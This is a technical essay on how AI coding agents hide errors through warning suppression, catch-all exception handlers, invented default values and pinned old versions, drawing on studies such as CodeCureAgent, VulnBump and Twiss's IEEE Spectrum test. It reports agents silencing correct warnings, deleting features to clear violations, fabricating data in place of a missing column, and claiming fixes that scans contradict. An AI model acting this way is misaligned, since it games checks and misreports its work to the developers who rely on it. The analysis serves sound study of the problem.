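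The correct form selects the rows and the column in one step:

```python
df.loc[df["bar"] > 5, "foo"] = 100
```

Agents are likely to meet this problem because pandas 3.0 came out after the training cutoffs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and much public code still follows the old pattern. In their release announcement, the pandas developers say that the end of chained assignment has the most impact of the changes to copying behavior.

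Chained assignment also shows that a suppressed deprecation warning doesn't always end in a crash. According to pandas' *What's new in 2.3.0 (June 4, 2025)*, the change to chained assignment was one that the developers could announce with a deprecation warning. Suppose an agent hid that warning with a global filter, assuming that outdated code would fail visibly after the upgrade. Under 3.0 the assignment stops working without crashing, and the same filter hides the new warning too.

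An agent can even silence this warning without a filter or a marker, by splitting the statement in two:

```python
foo = df["foo"]
foo[df["bar"] > 5] = 100
```

The warning disappears because changing `foo` on its own is legitimate, but `df` is still unchanged. The pandas guide shows the same outcome when a program extracts a column from a data frame and then edits it. The blog CodeCut demonstrates it for a selection of rows, and notes that pandas 3 raises no warning there. An agent that only watches for the warning would mistake the split for a repair. A test that compares `df["foo"].tolist()` with `[1, 2, 100]` catches the mistake in either form.

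### When suppression is right

Some warnings are false positives, which report a problem where there is none. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) gives an example from a Java project. The code checker SonarQube reported that a private field was unused, and its documentation advised deleting the field. However, the project used Lombok, a library that generates code, and the generated code used the field. Deleting it would have broken the program, so the right response was to suppress the warning. A later version of SonarQube recognizes this case.

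Suppression is also reasonable when a team breaks a rule on purpose, or when a warning comes from someone else's package and the maintainers already know about it.

Among human developers, though, a suppression is weak evidence that the warning was wrong. Hu and colleagues found that people suppressed warnings because of false positives, local coding conventions and misunderstandings of the message. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) found that false positives accounted for only a minor share of suppressions, and that many suppressions added technical debt, meaning shortcuts that someone has to fix later. An agent trained on public code has therefore learned from many examples of both justified and unjustified suppressions.

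Joos and colleagues built CodeCureAgent to make this decision explicit. It handles one SonarQube warning at a time and has to classify the warning before it may edit anything. A classification agent reads the rule's documentation and the surrounding code, and looks up where the project uses the flagged item. It then answers three questions:

- Does the rule really apply here?
- Might the developer have broken it on purpose?
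- Is a fix possible without breaking existing behavior?

It then labels the warning true or false and gives a reason. A repair agent then fixes the code if the label is "true" or adds a suppression if it is "false".

The repair agent can suppress a Java warning with a `//NOSONAR` comment, which hides all warnings on one line, or a `@SuppressWarnings` annotation, which hides one kind of warning across a whole method or class. The researchers told the agent to prefer the comment because the annotation might also hide warnings in code added later.

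Finally, an automatic approver builds the project, runs SonarQube again to confirm that the warning has gone and no new one has appeared, and runs the tests. If any step fails, the agent gets the error output and tries again.

The researchers ran the system on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. The system labeled 696 warnings true and 304 false, and 968 of its changes (96.8%) passed all three checks, compared with 62.8% and 67.6% for two earlier language-model tools running on the same model. Each warning took about four minutes and cost about 2.9 cents.

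One of the researchers then inspected 291 of the warnings by hand, one for each rule in the set. The agent had labeled 267 of them correctly (91.8%), and its final change was correct in 251 cases (86.3%). Of the 191 warnings it had labeled true, 186 were real problems. Of the 100 it had labeled false, 19 were real problems, so the agent silenced correct warnings about roughly 9% of the 205 real problems in the sample.

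The approver doesn't protect against this kind of mistake. A suppression comment doesn't affect the build or the tests, and it removes the warning whether or not the warning was right, so 303 of the 304 suppressions passed. Joos and colleagues regard a wrong suppression as a missed repair, which is less serious than an unwanted edit because the program behaves as before. This is a fair view of the effect on the program, but a wrong suppression also hides the warning from the next developer.

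These rates may not carry over to other settings. Almost nine in ten of the 1,000 warnings concerned style and maintainability rather than bugs, and a stronger model might classify them better. The hand-checked sample also gives rare rules the same weight as common ones. It is still worth having agents explain in writing why a warning is false before they suppress it, because the explanation gives the reviewer a claim to check, unlike a suppression marker alone.

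A wrong suppression can also mislead tools that run later. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examined 12 open-source security scanners built on language models. Two of them, one only in an optional mode, missed the flagged line because they obeyed suppression markers in the code. Their reports mentioned neither the marker nor the number of hidden findings. A report from such a scanner may therefore look clean because an agent suppressed a warning months earlier. Security reviews should use a scanner's option to ignore markers if it has one.

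### Do agents suppress more than people do?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often suppression markers, unchecked types or disabled lint rules occur in pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from agents and from human developers. Claims that agents suppress warnings more often than people do therefore rest on anecdotes.

Existing comparisons mostly measure other things. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) covers measures such as the number of people involved in each pull request. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares 33,596 pull requests from agents with 6,618 from people. Among the functions, classes and other named items that later changes removed, those from agents lasted a median of 3 days, compared with 34 days for those from people. The difference could mean that agents' code needs replacing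 sooner, or it could reflect the kind of task people give agents.

Researchers could use existing data to measure how often agents add suppression markers. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) describes AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by five agents, including Codex and Claude Code. AIDev includes line-by-line changes for 33,596 of them, from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. Researchers could count the markers that agents added per 1,000 new lines and compare the rate with that of human changes to the same projects. The search would also need to cover casts, warning filters and configuration files. Someone would still have to read a sample, because a raw count doesn't distinguish silenced errors from justified suppressions.

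Hu and colleagues provide a rough baseline for human code. In 46 Python projects that use Pylint, they counted 7,357 markers that suppress warnings, or 1.1 per 1,000 lines. Fourteen projects had none, while one had 3,200. About 10% of the markers concerned undefined names and missing attributes, the category that would include a call to a removed function. But these counts include every marker that had accumulated in the code, and a fair comparison with agents needs the rate at which people add new ones.

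*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested how current agents clear defects of a kind that a checker can report, though it didn't count markers either. Wynter planted 31 violations of project rules in 25 pull requests and had Claude Code review each pull request repeatedly. Running on Claude Fable 5.1 without outside help, the agent removed the violations in 80% of 125 runs but properly repaired them in only 45%. In the other 44 runs where the violations were gone, it had removed part of the new feature, usually by deleting or emptying a file that the pull request had added.

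When a commercial checker reported the violations and also flagged deleted files, the number of runs in which the agent removed features fell to zero. With the flagging of deleted files turned off, it rose to 17 of 125. The same change raised the count for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 2 to 29.

Deleting a feature removes the faulty code along with the violation, so it isn't silencing in the strict sense. But it shows that a cleared violation is weak evidence of a good repair. Wynter's company sells the checker, and the agents couldn't compile code or run tests, so the exact rates need independent confirmation.

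### Rules for a suppression that has to stay

A suppression should cover as little as possible. Suppose that `reportlib`, an imaginary package, calls a pandas function that will disappear in version 4.0. The project can't fix the package, but it can limit the filter to that one call:

```python
# reportlib 4 calls a deprecated pandas function; reportlib 5 fixes this.
# Remove after upgrading reportlib, or by 2027-03-31 at the latest.
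with warnings.catch_warnings():
    warnings.filterwarnings("ignore", category=pd.errors.Pandas4Warning)
    table = reportlib.build(df)
```

Python restores the earlier filters at the end of the `with` block. `Pandas4Warning`, one of several categories added in pandas 3.0, covers only changes due in version 4.0. A `ChainedAssignmentError` inside the block would still appear.

The comment above a suppressed warning gives the reason and an expiry date. The reason should be something a reviewer can check, such as a release note or a bug report, because "not relevant" could be written about any warning. A date in a comment does nothing by itself, so the project needs a small script that fails the build when a date has passed.

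Projects should also look for suppressions that no longer hide anything. Hu and colleagues studied ten projects closely and found that 50.8% of the suppression markers were unused in this way. This often happens when a developer fixes the code but forgets to remove the marker. The leftover marker can then hide the next warning of the same kind, and the researchers found six that later did.

Pylint has a check for this, but Pylint's *useless-suppression / I0021* documentation warns that it is off by default and doesn't make the run fail when it finds something. This command changes both:

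```
pylint --enable=useless-suppression --fail-on=I0021 src/
```

Mypy has a similar setting, `warn_unused_ignores`, for type errors. Python has no such check for warning filters. To find out whether a filter still hides anything, someone has to remove it and rerun the code, or rerun it with warnings turned into errors, as the section on checking a finished change describes.

None of these checks can find a marker that hides a real problem, because such a marker is in use. A person has to read each new suppression, which is practical only if there are few of them and they are easy to see. Preventing an agent from editing the configuration of linters, type checkers and warning filters helps, as Wynter did by making the projects' rule files read-only. The agent can still add a marker to a line of code, but it appears in the change next to the code it affects.

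## Catching every exception and substituting a value

A suppression marker leaves a program's behavior alone. An exception handler changes it, because the program carries on past a line that failed. In Python, a `try` block holds the code that might fail, and an `except` block holds what to do if it does. Suppose an agent gets the `AttributeError` from the running example and wraps the call:

```python
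def add_row(df, row):
    try:
        df = df.append(row, ignore_index=True)
    except Exception:
        pass
    return df
```

Catching `Exception` makes this a broad handler, and `pass` does nothing.

### How the row disappears

Under pandas 2, the call to `append` raises the `AttributeError` before the assignment happens, so `df` still refers to the old data frame. An `AttributeError` is a kind of `Exception`, so the handler catches it and discards it, along with its message naming the missing method. The function returns the old data frame, so the calling code receives a valid table and the program ends with the exit code for success.

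If a program calls `add_row` once for each of 500 orders, all 500 are missing from the result. Under pandas 1.3, the same function adds all of them, so two colleagues can run the same code on the same orders and get different totals.

The handler also hides errors that have nothing to do with `append`. If someone later misspells a variable inside the `try` block, the function still returns the old data frame instead of raising an error. A type checker can still report the missing method.

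### What the handler leaves behind

Agents sometimes put code in the handler. Suppose the data frame has one column of 40 amounts, and the call should have added a 41st.

| In the handler | The data frame afterwards | Trace of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| `pass` | 40 rows | None |
| `logging.warning("could not add row")` | 40 rows | One log line, without the cause |
| `df = pd.DataFrame()` | Empty, so the 40 earlier rows are gone too | None, but someone may notice an empty table |
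| `df.loc[len(df)] = 0` | 41 rows, the last with an invented amount of 0 | None, and the row count is right |

The empty table does the most damage to the data but is the easiest to spot. The invented zero is harder to find because the obvious check, counting rows, doesn't reveal it.

Logging a caught error helps only if somebody reads the log. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, describes a journal app with a button that generates a summary of the day's entry. When the call behind the button failed, the agent's code caught the error and wrote it to the browser's developer console, while the page went on showing "Generating…". People who build apps by chatting with an agent rarely open that console, so they would probably not learn that the call had failed.

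A log entry can also omit the cause of an error even when the original error message included it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in one production agent system, traces an outage to a provider whose free quota had run out. The provider's response contained that explanation, but each layer of software passed on less of it, and the last one kept only a status code and a short reason.

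Telling agents to log more doesn't reliably work. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,550 pull requests from agents in 81 open-source projects. Agents failed to comply with 67% of explicit requests for logging. Humans made 72.5% of the later repairs to log statements, usually without mentioning the problem in a review. The study covers logging in general, so it doesn't show how often agents log an exception they have just swallowed.

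Default values cause trouble when the next reader mistakes them for real results. In the same production system, a summary function counted the checks that had failed but not the ones that had crashed, so it printed "all invariants hold" while many checks were crashing. Elsewhere in that system, 67 checks ran an empty string of code for months and passed every time. The developers found out only when they deliberately broke something to test a new check and the check didn't fail.

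An empty result is an especially tempting default, and agents themselves misread it. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents that query live web services. Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended on a response with zero rows. In 11 of those, the agent retried with another search term, but no retry found anything because the agent was guessing at terms the service had never shown it. Silent failures led the agent to claim falsely that there were no matches in 41% of cases, and in 28% it did so without hedging. In 12%, it reported a made-up figure. Most answers did contain some hedge. The services returned these empty results, but an agent that gets an empty data frame from an existing exception handler knows just as little about why it is empty.

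DAPLab also describes a case of invented data in the same journal app. The agent had used a placeholder instead of asking for a real access key, so the call to the language model failed. The user saw fixed text beginning "Today was a good day…" where the summary should have been. The stuck button in the other case gave the user more reason to suspect a problem.

Both cases come from a study in which the lab built more than 15 applications with five tools: Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit. Testing ran to November 2025, and Claude and Cline both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers recorded hundreds of failures and sorted them into nine patterns, one of which is exception and error handling. They conclude that agents prioritize runnable code over correct code and repeatedly suppress errors that the user should see. The study shows that current tools did this in realistic projects, but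 it gives no rates, so we can't tell how often.

### Twiss's test with a column that does not exist

Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds risk models for lenders, compared older and newer models on this choice between reporting and inventing. He published the result in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in January 2026 as *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse*. His program loaded a table and used a column that the table didn't have:

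```python
df = pd.read_csv("data.csv")
df["new_column"] = df["index_value"] + 1
```

Python stops at the second line with an error that names the missing column. Twiss sent the error to nine versions of ChatGPT, mostly variants of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and asked each to fix it and return only finished code. No edit to the code can supply the missing data, so the best response was to say so, or to write code that helps find the problem. He ran ten trials per model and graded each answer as helpful, useless (such as repeating the question) or counterproductive (such as creating fake data to avoid the error).

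- GPT-4 ignored the ban on commentary three times and explained that the column was probably missing. Six times it wrote code that would raise an error, or fill the new column with an error message, if the column wasn't there. Once it repeated the original code.
- GPT-4.1 printed the table's column names in nine of ten trials, with a comment suggesting that the user check for the missing one.
- GPT-5 replaced the missing column with the row number in all ten trials:

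```python
df["new_column"] = df.index + 1
```

This line runs and fills the column with 1, 2, 3 and so on. The output doesn't show that these numbers are unrelated to whatever `index_value` was supposed to hold. Twiss also tried Anthropic's Claude models and reported a similar trend, but gave no counts.

GPT-5's answer contains no `try` or `except`, so a reviewer who searches for exception handlers to find silenced errors will miss it, just as a search for suppression markers misses a cast.

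GPT-5 substituted the index in all ten trials of this prompt. If it did so with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of that result would be *p*¹⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* is under about 0.74. So the true rate for this prompt was probably above 74%. More trials would make that estimate more precise, but the test has only one task, so they wouldn't measure how GPT-5 behaves on other prompts.

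The task is also unusual because every data frame has an index, so the column name `index_value` suggests a replacement. GPT-5 may have guessed that the user meant the index. That was a reasonable guess, but the model should have raised it with the user instead of acting on it silently. A missing column called `household_income` has no obvious replacement, and the same model might have behaved differently. Testing this with a dozen column names would take an afternoon.

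Twiss graded the answers himself and was generous to GPT-4. He describes all ten of its answers as useful, although the one that repeated the original code fits his own definition of useless. Correcting this lowers the count to nine out of ten, which doesn't change the overall conclusion.

The instruction to return only code matters more, because it took away the most natural way to report a problem. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how much the required format affects whether models make up answers. It gave thirteen models questions that the input couldn't answer, such as the mood of the replies to a post whose replies weren't visible. When answering in free text, GPT-5.5 reported 98% of the time that there was no reply data. When the answer had to fit a form with required fields, ten of the thirteen models made something up every time. Adding an "insufficient evidence" option helped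 only the leading commercial models, and all nine open-weight models ignored it.

A code-only reply is less restrictive than such a form, because code can contain comments and raise exceptions. GPT-4.1 used a comment under the same instruction. So the instruction doesn't fully account for GPT-5's behavior, but the test did measure that behavior under an instruction that discouraged explanation. These trials don't show how GPT-5 would have answered a plain "fix this error", or whether training on users' approval caused the decline, as Twiss conjectures.

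Nobody appears to have repeated the test with models released in 2026. Usman included a newer model in an experiment and found the same kind of behavior, but the task was filling in forms rather than repairing code.

The models in Twiss's test also couldn't open the file. A coding agent can, and printing `df.columns` takes one step. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* includes a root-cause prompt for this kind of search, in which the agent traces a failure back to the line where the program's state first goes wrong. Here the search leads from the addition back to `data.csv`.

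The software around an agent can enforce the check too. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces RADAR, a system for agents that analyze data. Before running a database query, RADAR checks its column names against the loaded tables and rejects the query if any are unknown. It can also check the values in a filter. If a complete list of a column's entries contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States" and shows the agent the real entries. If it has seen only part of the column, it lets the query through, because the value might be in the rest.

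Yan and colleagues first audited an earlier agent, DS-STAR, on three benchmarks. Of its 580 runs that scored zero, 405 had delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure. RADAR cut that number to 289 on the same 1,054 tasks with the same model. It also cut the runs that delivered nothing from 84 to 24, so the drop in wrong answers didn't come just from refusing more often. The remaining 289 are mostly a different problem. Many came from picking the wrong rows or the wrong definition, which can happen even when every column name in the query exists.

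### How often agents write broad handlers

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran code checkers before and after each of about 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) that carry an AI tool's signature. Broad exception handling accounts for 41,374, or 8.5%, of the issues these commits introduced. That is roughly one for every seven commits, but these issues are unevenly spread, since no assistant introduced an issue of any kind in more than 14.8% of its commits. The paper does not compare this count with one for human-written commits.

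In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) describes a scanner he wrote to find code that conceals its own failures. His typical example is a function that tries to save data, catches any exception, logs a warning and returns the status "ok". He ran the scanner on 955 files from agents' pull requests and 955 human-written files, matched by language and size. It found 42% more exception-handling failures in the agents' files (263) than in the human ones (185).

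Parris's results call for caution because he works alone and built the scanner to test his own hypothesis that training rewards code that avoids visible crashes. The scanner can't distinguish justified handlers from unjustified ones, and he didn't match the files by what they do, although networking code needs more handlers than arithmetic code. A few files can also change the totals substantially. In his smaller pilot study, one human-written file accounted for 22 of the 32 serious findings in its group. Still, the two groups had similar counts of scattered fallbacks (33 for agents, 35 for humans) and ambiguous return values (30 and 32), which suggests that the scanner doesn't simply flag agents' code more often. The agents' excess is therefore in swallowed exceptions, and the study offers no evidence that agents substitute values more often than people do.

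Tests rarely run exception handlers. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, measured which lines of merged agent changes the projects' tests execute. In Python, tests never ran 81.0% of the added lines classified as exception handling. They also missed 63.1% of ordinary assignments, so much of the missing coverage is due to poor testing in general. The difference is larger in Java, where tests missed 86.0% of exception handling and 16.1% of assignments, although the exception-handling figure is based on only 43 lines. Unlike most handlers, the `append` handler runs on every call under pandas 2, so one test that counts the rows would expose it.

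Linters report broad exception handlers, but usually as a minor matter. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software engineering agents, includes a task in which the agent has to clear Pylint's complaints. The task's instructions list broad handlers under best practice and maintainability, next to unused arguments, and tell the agent to address the most critical violations first. An agent that follows them will probably leave broad handlers for last.

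Agents also leave out error handling where it is needed. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined agents' changes to build files, the scripts that turn source code into a finished program. Agents introduced 364 quality problems into 66 of the files, and 63 of the problems were missing error handling. Simply telling agents to write fewer handlers would make this worse.

### The case for carrying on

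Continuing after an error is sometimes better than stopping. Martin Rinard and colleagues argued for this in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (2004). They built a C compiler that changes what a program does when it accesses memory out of bounds, for example by writing past the end of an array. The program discards invalid writes, uses made-up values for invalid reads, and keeps running.

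When the researchers attacked the web server Apache, the mail server Sendmail and other programs, the modified versions kept serving their legitimate users, while the same attacks disabled the ordinary versions. This worked even though the modification sounds like a deliberate version of the worst row of the table above. Rinard and colleagues explain that such servers handle one request after another and carry little over between them, so an invented value usually spoils only the request that caused it.

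Many web services use milder fallbacks. If an online shop's personal recommendation system is down, the page can show bestsellers instead. The customer loses very little, and the operators receive an alert about the failure.

Neither argument applies well to the `append` call. A data frame accumulates rows, so a lost row is missing from every total computed from it. Rinard's servers ran into errors that nobody had found yet, at a moment when nobody could repair them. The agent has the error message and can look up the cause in a minute. The bestsellers are also real products, while an amount of 0 is false for an order that someone paid for.

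The opposing principle is fail-fast design, in which a program stops as soon as one of its assumptions turns out to be false. The error then appears close to its cause and before bad data has spread. Parris argues that systems that must refuse to act when they are uncertain, such as those that enforce compliance rules, need to fail fast.

The best-known evidence of the harm done by poor error handlers comes from *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, which Ding Yuan and colleagues presented at the systems conference OSDI in 2014. They examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used distributed systems, including Cassandra and HBase. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that they took down the service or lost data for most users. In 92% of those 48, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it badly. In 35% of the 48, the mistake was trivial, such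 as a handler that was empty, only wrote to a log, or contained a note to finish it later.

Another of the trivial mistakes complicates the case for failing fast. Some handlers caught far more exceptions than the programmer had in mind and shut down the whole cluster over a harmless one. Like the silent `append` handler, they applied one response to errors the programmer had never considered. Because the study started from failures, it left out handlers that quietly prevented an outage, and nobody knows how many of those there were. All of this code predates coding agents.

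### When a handler is sound

A handler is a claim that the author knows what went wrong and that carrying on is safe. It can only be true if the handler names the exception it expects, the author knows why that exception occurs, and whoever uses the result can see that the program took a fallback. Take a report that needs the day's exchange rates, from a bank that publishes no file on public holidays:

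```python
try:
    rates = pd.read_csv("rates_today.csv")
except FileNotFoundError:
    rates = pd.read_csv("rates_yesterday.csv")
    notices.append("No rates published today; using yesterday's.")
```

Here `notices` is an ordinary list that the program prints at the top of the report.

Because the handler names a specific exception, other errors can still stop the program. If the agent had also passed `squeeze=True` to the first `read_csv`, an argument that pandas removed in version 2.0, Python would raise a `TypeError`, which this handler wouldn't catch, and the program would stop. With `except Exception`, the report would use yesterday's rates every day, with a notice wrongly attributing the problem to the bank.

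Catching a named exception doesn't solve the problem either. Replacing `except Exception` with `except AttributeError` around the `append` call passes the linter but still loses the row. The exception occurs because the code is wrong, and it will occur on every run until someone changes the code. Handlers are for conditions that vary while the code stays right, like a missing file or a dropped connection, and an inherited error is never one of these. If an agent can explain an exception only by a mistake in its own call, it should correct the call.

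The fallback has to be visible to whoever relies on the result, so reporting it only in a console or log they never open is not enough. Parris calls this failure truthfulness, meaning that a program's output accurately reflects whether it succeeded.

A warning next to a plausible number isn't enough to keep another agent from giving a wrong answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested this with web services that return wrong data without an error. Agents that received a suspect value with a warning often noticed and even mentioned the warning, yet 70.1% of their answers were wrong. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%. Withholding the value reduced it to 1.7% overall and to no more than 4% for any model.

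This is a reason for code that agents will call to raise an exception rather than return a default with a note attached. If a table needs an entry, marking it as missing is better than entering a zero, but that can still hide the failure. By default, pandas skips missing values when it adds up a column, so the total looks complete.

If a function can't continue but its caller might know what to do, the handler can add context and pass the failure on:

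```python
except FileNotFoundError as error:
    raise RuntimeError("No exchange rates for today") from error
```

The `from error` clause attaches the original exception to the new one. *When Errors Become Narratives* likewise concludes from its expired-quota outage that every layer should preserve the cause it received from the layer below.

A handler also needs a test that makes it run. For the exchange rates, one test deletes today's file and checks that the notice appears. Another corrupts the file and checks that the program stops.

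## Pinning an old version to keep outdated code working

An agent can also make the failing `append` call work by installing a version of pandas that still has the method. Unlike the exception handler, this loses no rows, and the program's output is correct. But the agent still believes that current data frames have an `append` method, and the project now depends on an old version of pandas.

### How a project sets its versions

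A project lists the packages it depends on in a manifest, such as `requirements.txt` for Python, `package.json` for JavaScript or `pom.xml` for Java projects built with Maven. Each entry names a package and can limit the acceptable versions. A package manager such as pip looks for a set of versions that satisfies every limit, including those that packages place on each other, and downloads those versions from a registry such as PyPI, the main one for Python.

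A pin is an entry that fixes one version or excludes newer ones. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, call a dependency stale if its entry doesn't fetch the package's latest release. At the time of their study, the latest pandas was 3.0.6:

| Entry in the manifest | What a fresh install fetches | Stale? |
|---|---|---|
| `pandas` | 3.0.6 | No |
| `pandas>=1.3` | 3.0.6 | No |
| `pandas==3.0.6` | 3.0.6 | Not until the next release |
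| `pandas<2` | 1.5.3, the last release before 2.0 | Yes |
| `pandas==1.5.3` | 1.5.3 | Yes |

Many projects also keep a lockfile, which records the exact version of every installed package, including packages that the project's own dependencies need (transitive dependencies), so that later installs use the same versions. A lockfile can hold pandas at 1.5.3 even if the manifest says `pandas>=1.3`, so a reviewer has to read both. An install command in a setup script, such as `pip install "pandas<2"`, can pin a version without changing either file.

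### The outdated call works again

Suppose the manifest lists `pandas` with no version limit, and the tests fail with the `AttributeError` from the running example. The agent changes the entry to `pandas<2` and reinstalls. Under version 1.5.3, `append` works but prints a `FutureWarning`, and a pin below 1.4 would remove the warning too. Tests of the program's results can't reveal the pin, because those results are correct.

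The misconception can then spread, because the next agent finds a project in which `append` is common and works. Wang and colleagues found that models used a deprecated call far more often when the surrounding code had originally used it, so each new feature may add more calls for someone to replace later.

New code can also depend on old behavior that nobody knows has changed. The earlier examples of chained assignment and searching for the word "None" both work under pandas 1.5.3, so code that does either passes its tests while the pin lasts. Once someone moves the project to pandas 3, the `append` calls crash, but these two go wrong without raising an exception.

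### What the pin costs later

Pinning an old version can block security fixes. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow et al., 2026) reports data from Snyk, a company that scans projects for known vulnerabilities in their dependencies. A fixed version existed for 94% of the findings, but users had resolved only about 10%. In Python projects, the nearest fixed release was a new major version in 29% of cases, and a limit such as `<2` excludes the next major version. These figures cover many packages and don't show whether pandas 1.5.3 is vulnerable.

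Pins also cause dependency conflicts. Suppose the developers want to upgrade `reportlib`, the imaginary package from the section on warnings, to version 5, which requires pandas 2 or later. The package manager can't satisfy both requirements, so the agent either removes the pandas pin or pins `reportlib` as well. Because pandas 1.5.3 came out in January 2023, before Python 3.12 and NumPy 2, a project pinned to it may also need older versions of Python and NumPy.

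An old Python version can then block other fixes. Pasiunaite and colleagues recorded 15 failed upgrades by Claude Code, working without a vulnerability scanner, in which the fixed release needed a newer Python than the project used. The agent had required the fixed release only on newer Python versions, so the project still got the vulnerable one.

Finally, pinning makes the later migration larger, when migrating now is often a small job. *TimeMachine-bench* (Fujii, Morishita and colleagues, 2026) collects Python projects whose tests broke after dependency updates, including a real case of the running example. A tool for validating genetics data called `append` on a data frame and passed two arguments to `read_csv` that pandas 2 no longer accepts. The agent had to discover these errors one after another, but the researchers rated the whole repair at under 15 minutes for a person. In their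 hand-checked set of 100 projects, the median repair changed two lines. The set excludes repairs that would take a person more than two hours, so it makes migration look easier than it is.

Agents have more trouble with larger version jumps. In VulnBump, Claude Code without a scanner completed 70% of upgrades within a major version but 42% of upgrades to a new major version. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 203 upgrades that had needed changes to the source code, and the best agent completed 49.3%. The failures were most often labeled incomplete migration, meaning the agent updated only some of the affected code. Neither study measured the effect of delaying an upgrade, because both compared different upgrades rather than the same upgrade made early and late.

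Delaying an upgrade also lets silent changes accumulate. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 upgrades that changed what a library does without changing how programs call it. In one case, a chatbot plugin moved from version 3.10.1 of the JavaScript library lodash to 4.17.21. A call that used to return three random items now returned one, because the function no longer used the requested number. The plugin ended up with an empty list and six tests failed, but the errors named only the test file. Across the 100 cases, the old and new library code differed by a median of 115,866 lines, far too many for an agent to read through to find the cause.

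### Two acts behind the same line

A reviewer who finds `pandas<2` in a finished change can't tell from that line why the agent added it. The agent may have written the limit from memory when it set up the project, before anything had failed. That is itself an inherited error, and usually a silent one, because the old version installs and runs. Or the agent may have added the limit to get rid of the `AttributeError`, which is silencing. The session log shows whether the agent added the limit before or after the error.

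Looking up the current version of a package prevents an agent from pinning an old one by mistake. Pinning pandas to escape an error needs a different remedy, because an agent may do that even when it has the current version number.

Most of the published evidence concerns the first act. Benchmarks of repairs after breaking updates seem the natural place to look for the second, but they generally exclude it by design:

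- The repair prompt in *Byam* (2025) tells the model to work only on the client code, meaning the code that uses the library.
- In Reyes, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates*, agents write small programs that rewrite outdated calls. A repair counts only if that program alone makes the project compile with the new version.
- Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RepoRescue*, forbid agents to edit dependency declarations or install packages.
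- The lodash benchmark forbids downgrading the library or switching to another version.
- Fujii and colleagues call downgrading the most straightforward solution, and chose their 100 checked projects so that edits to Python files alone could repair them.

These rules make sense for measuring migration skill, but they remove the choice that matters here.

*Update from Hell* comes closer, with a failure label, "no upgrade attempted", for runs that kept the old dependency. The label applied to 154 of 1,262 failures (12%) overall, but to 70 of 150 with Gemini 3.5 Flash in the agent program OpenCode and 1 of 103 with GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI. Two language models assigned the labels, and a third settled their frequent disagreements. The label also covers agents that did nothing, so it doesn't show how often agents chose to go back to the old version.

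The nearest evidence is in VulnBump, where Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to upgrade vulnerable dependencies in 43 real projects. Without a scanner, it stayed within the old major version in 30 of its 307 attempts. It did so in 10 attempts even when the prompt named the target version. In one of those, it moved a Spring Boot package to 2.7.18 when the target was 3.5.15. Pasiunaite and colleagues call this avoidance. Without the scanner, the agent failed 124 tasks, and in 70 of them it claimed to have fixed vulnerabilities that a new scan still found.

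The build and the tests barely revealed this. On those checks and a clean install, Claude Code with the scanner, Claude Code without it and Snyk's own repair agent each passed between 92.8% and 93.8% of tasks. Adding the vulnerability scan lowered their pass rates to 77.5%, 59.6% and 90.2%, respectively. Snyk sells both the scanner used to judge the results and the agent that scored highest, and vulnerability databases can differ on which release is safe, so the size of the gap needs independent confirmation. An agent may also have stayed on an old major version out of caution rather than in response to an error.

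Nobody appears to have published a count of how often agents respond to an exception by pinning an older version of the library. Fujii and colleagues' full collection of 1,145 broken projects would suit such a study if researchers let agents edit the manifest and recorded the agents' changes. The collection includes some projects for which a downgrade is the sensible repair.

### Stale versions from memory

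Sharma and colleagues measured the first act directly. They wrote 60 short tasks, ten for each of six ecosystems (a language or service together with its packages). Each task calls for a feature that one very popular package provides, but the prompt includes neither the package's name nor a version. One task is to create a Python project for heavy numerical computation, which suggests NumPy. Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each attempted every task three times.

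The researchers left out runs in which the agent never declared the expected package, mostly because it wrote the feature itself. Of the rest, Opus declared a stale version in 42 of 146 runs (29%) and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39%). The rates differ sharply between ecosystems:

| Ecosystem | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
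| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go modules | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |

GitHub Actions is a service that runs jobs such as tests whenever a project changes. A workflow file lists ready-made steps and their versions, and no package manager command fills those in. Both agents typed a version from memory, for example `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was v7.0.1. For Python, they mostly ran `uv add`, which looks up the latest release and writes it into the manifest, but sometimes they wrote an open-ended `>=` range by hand.

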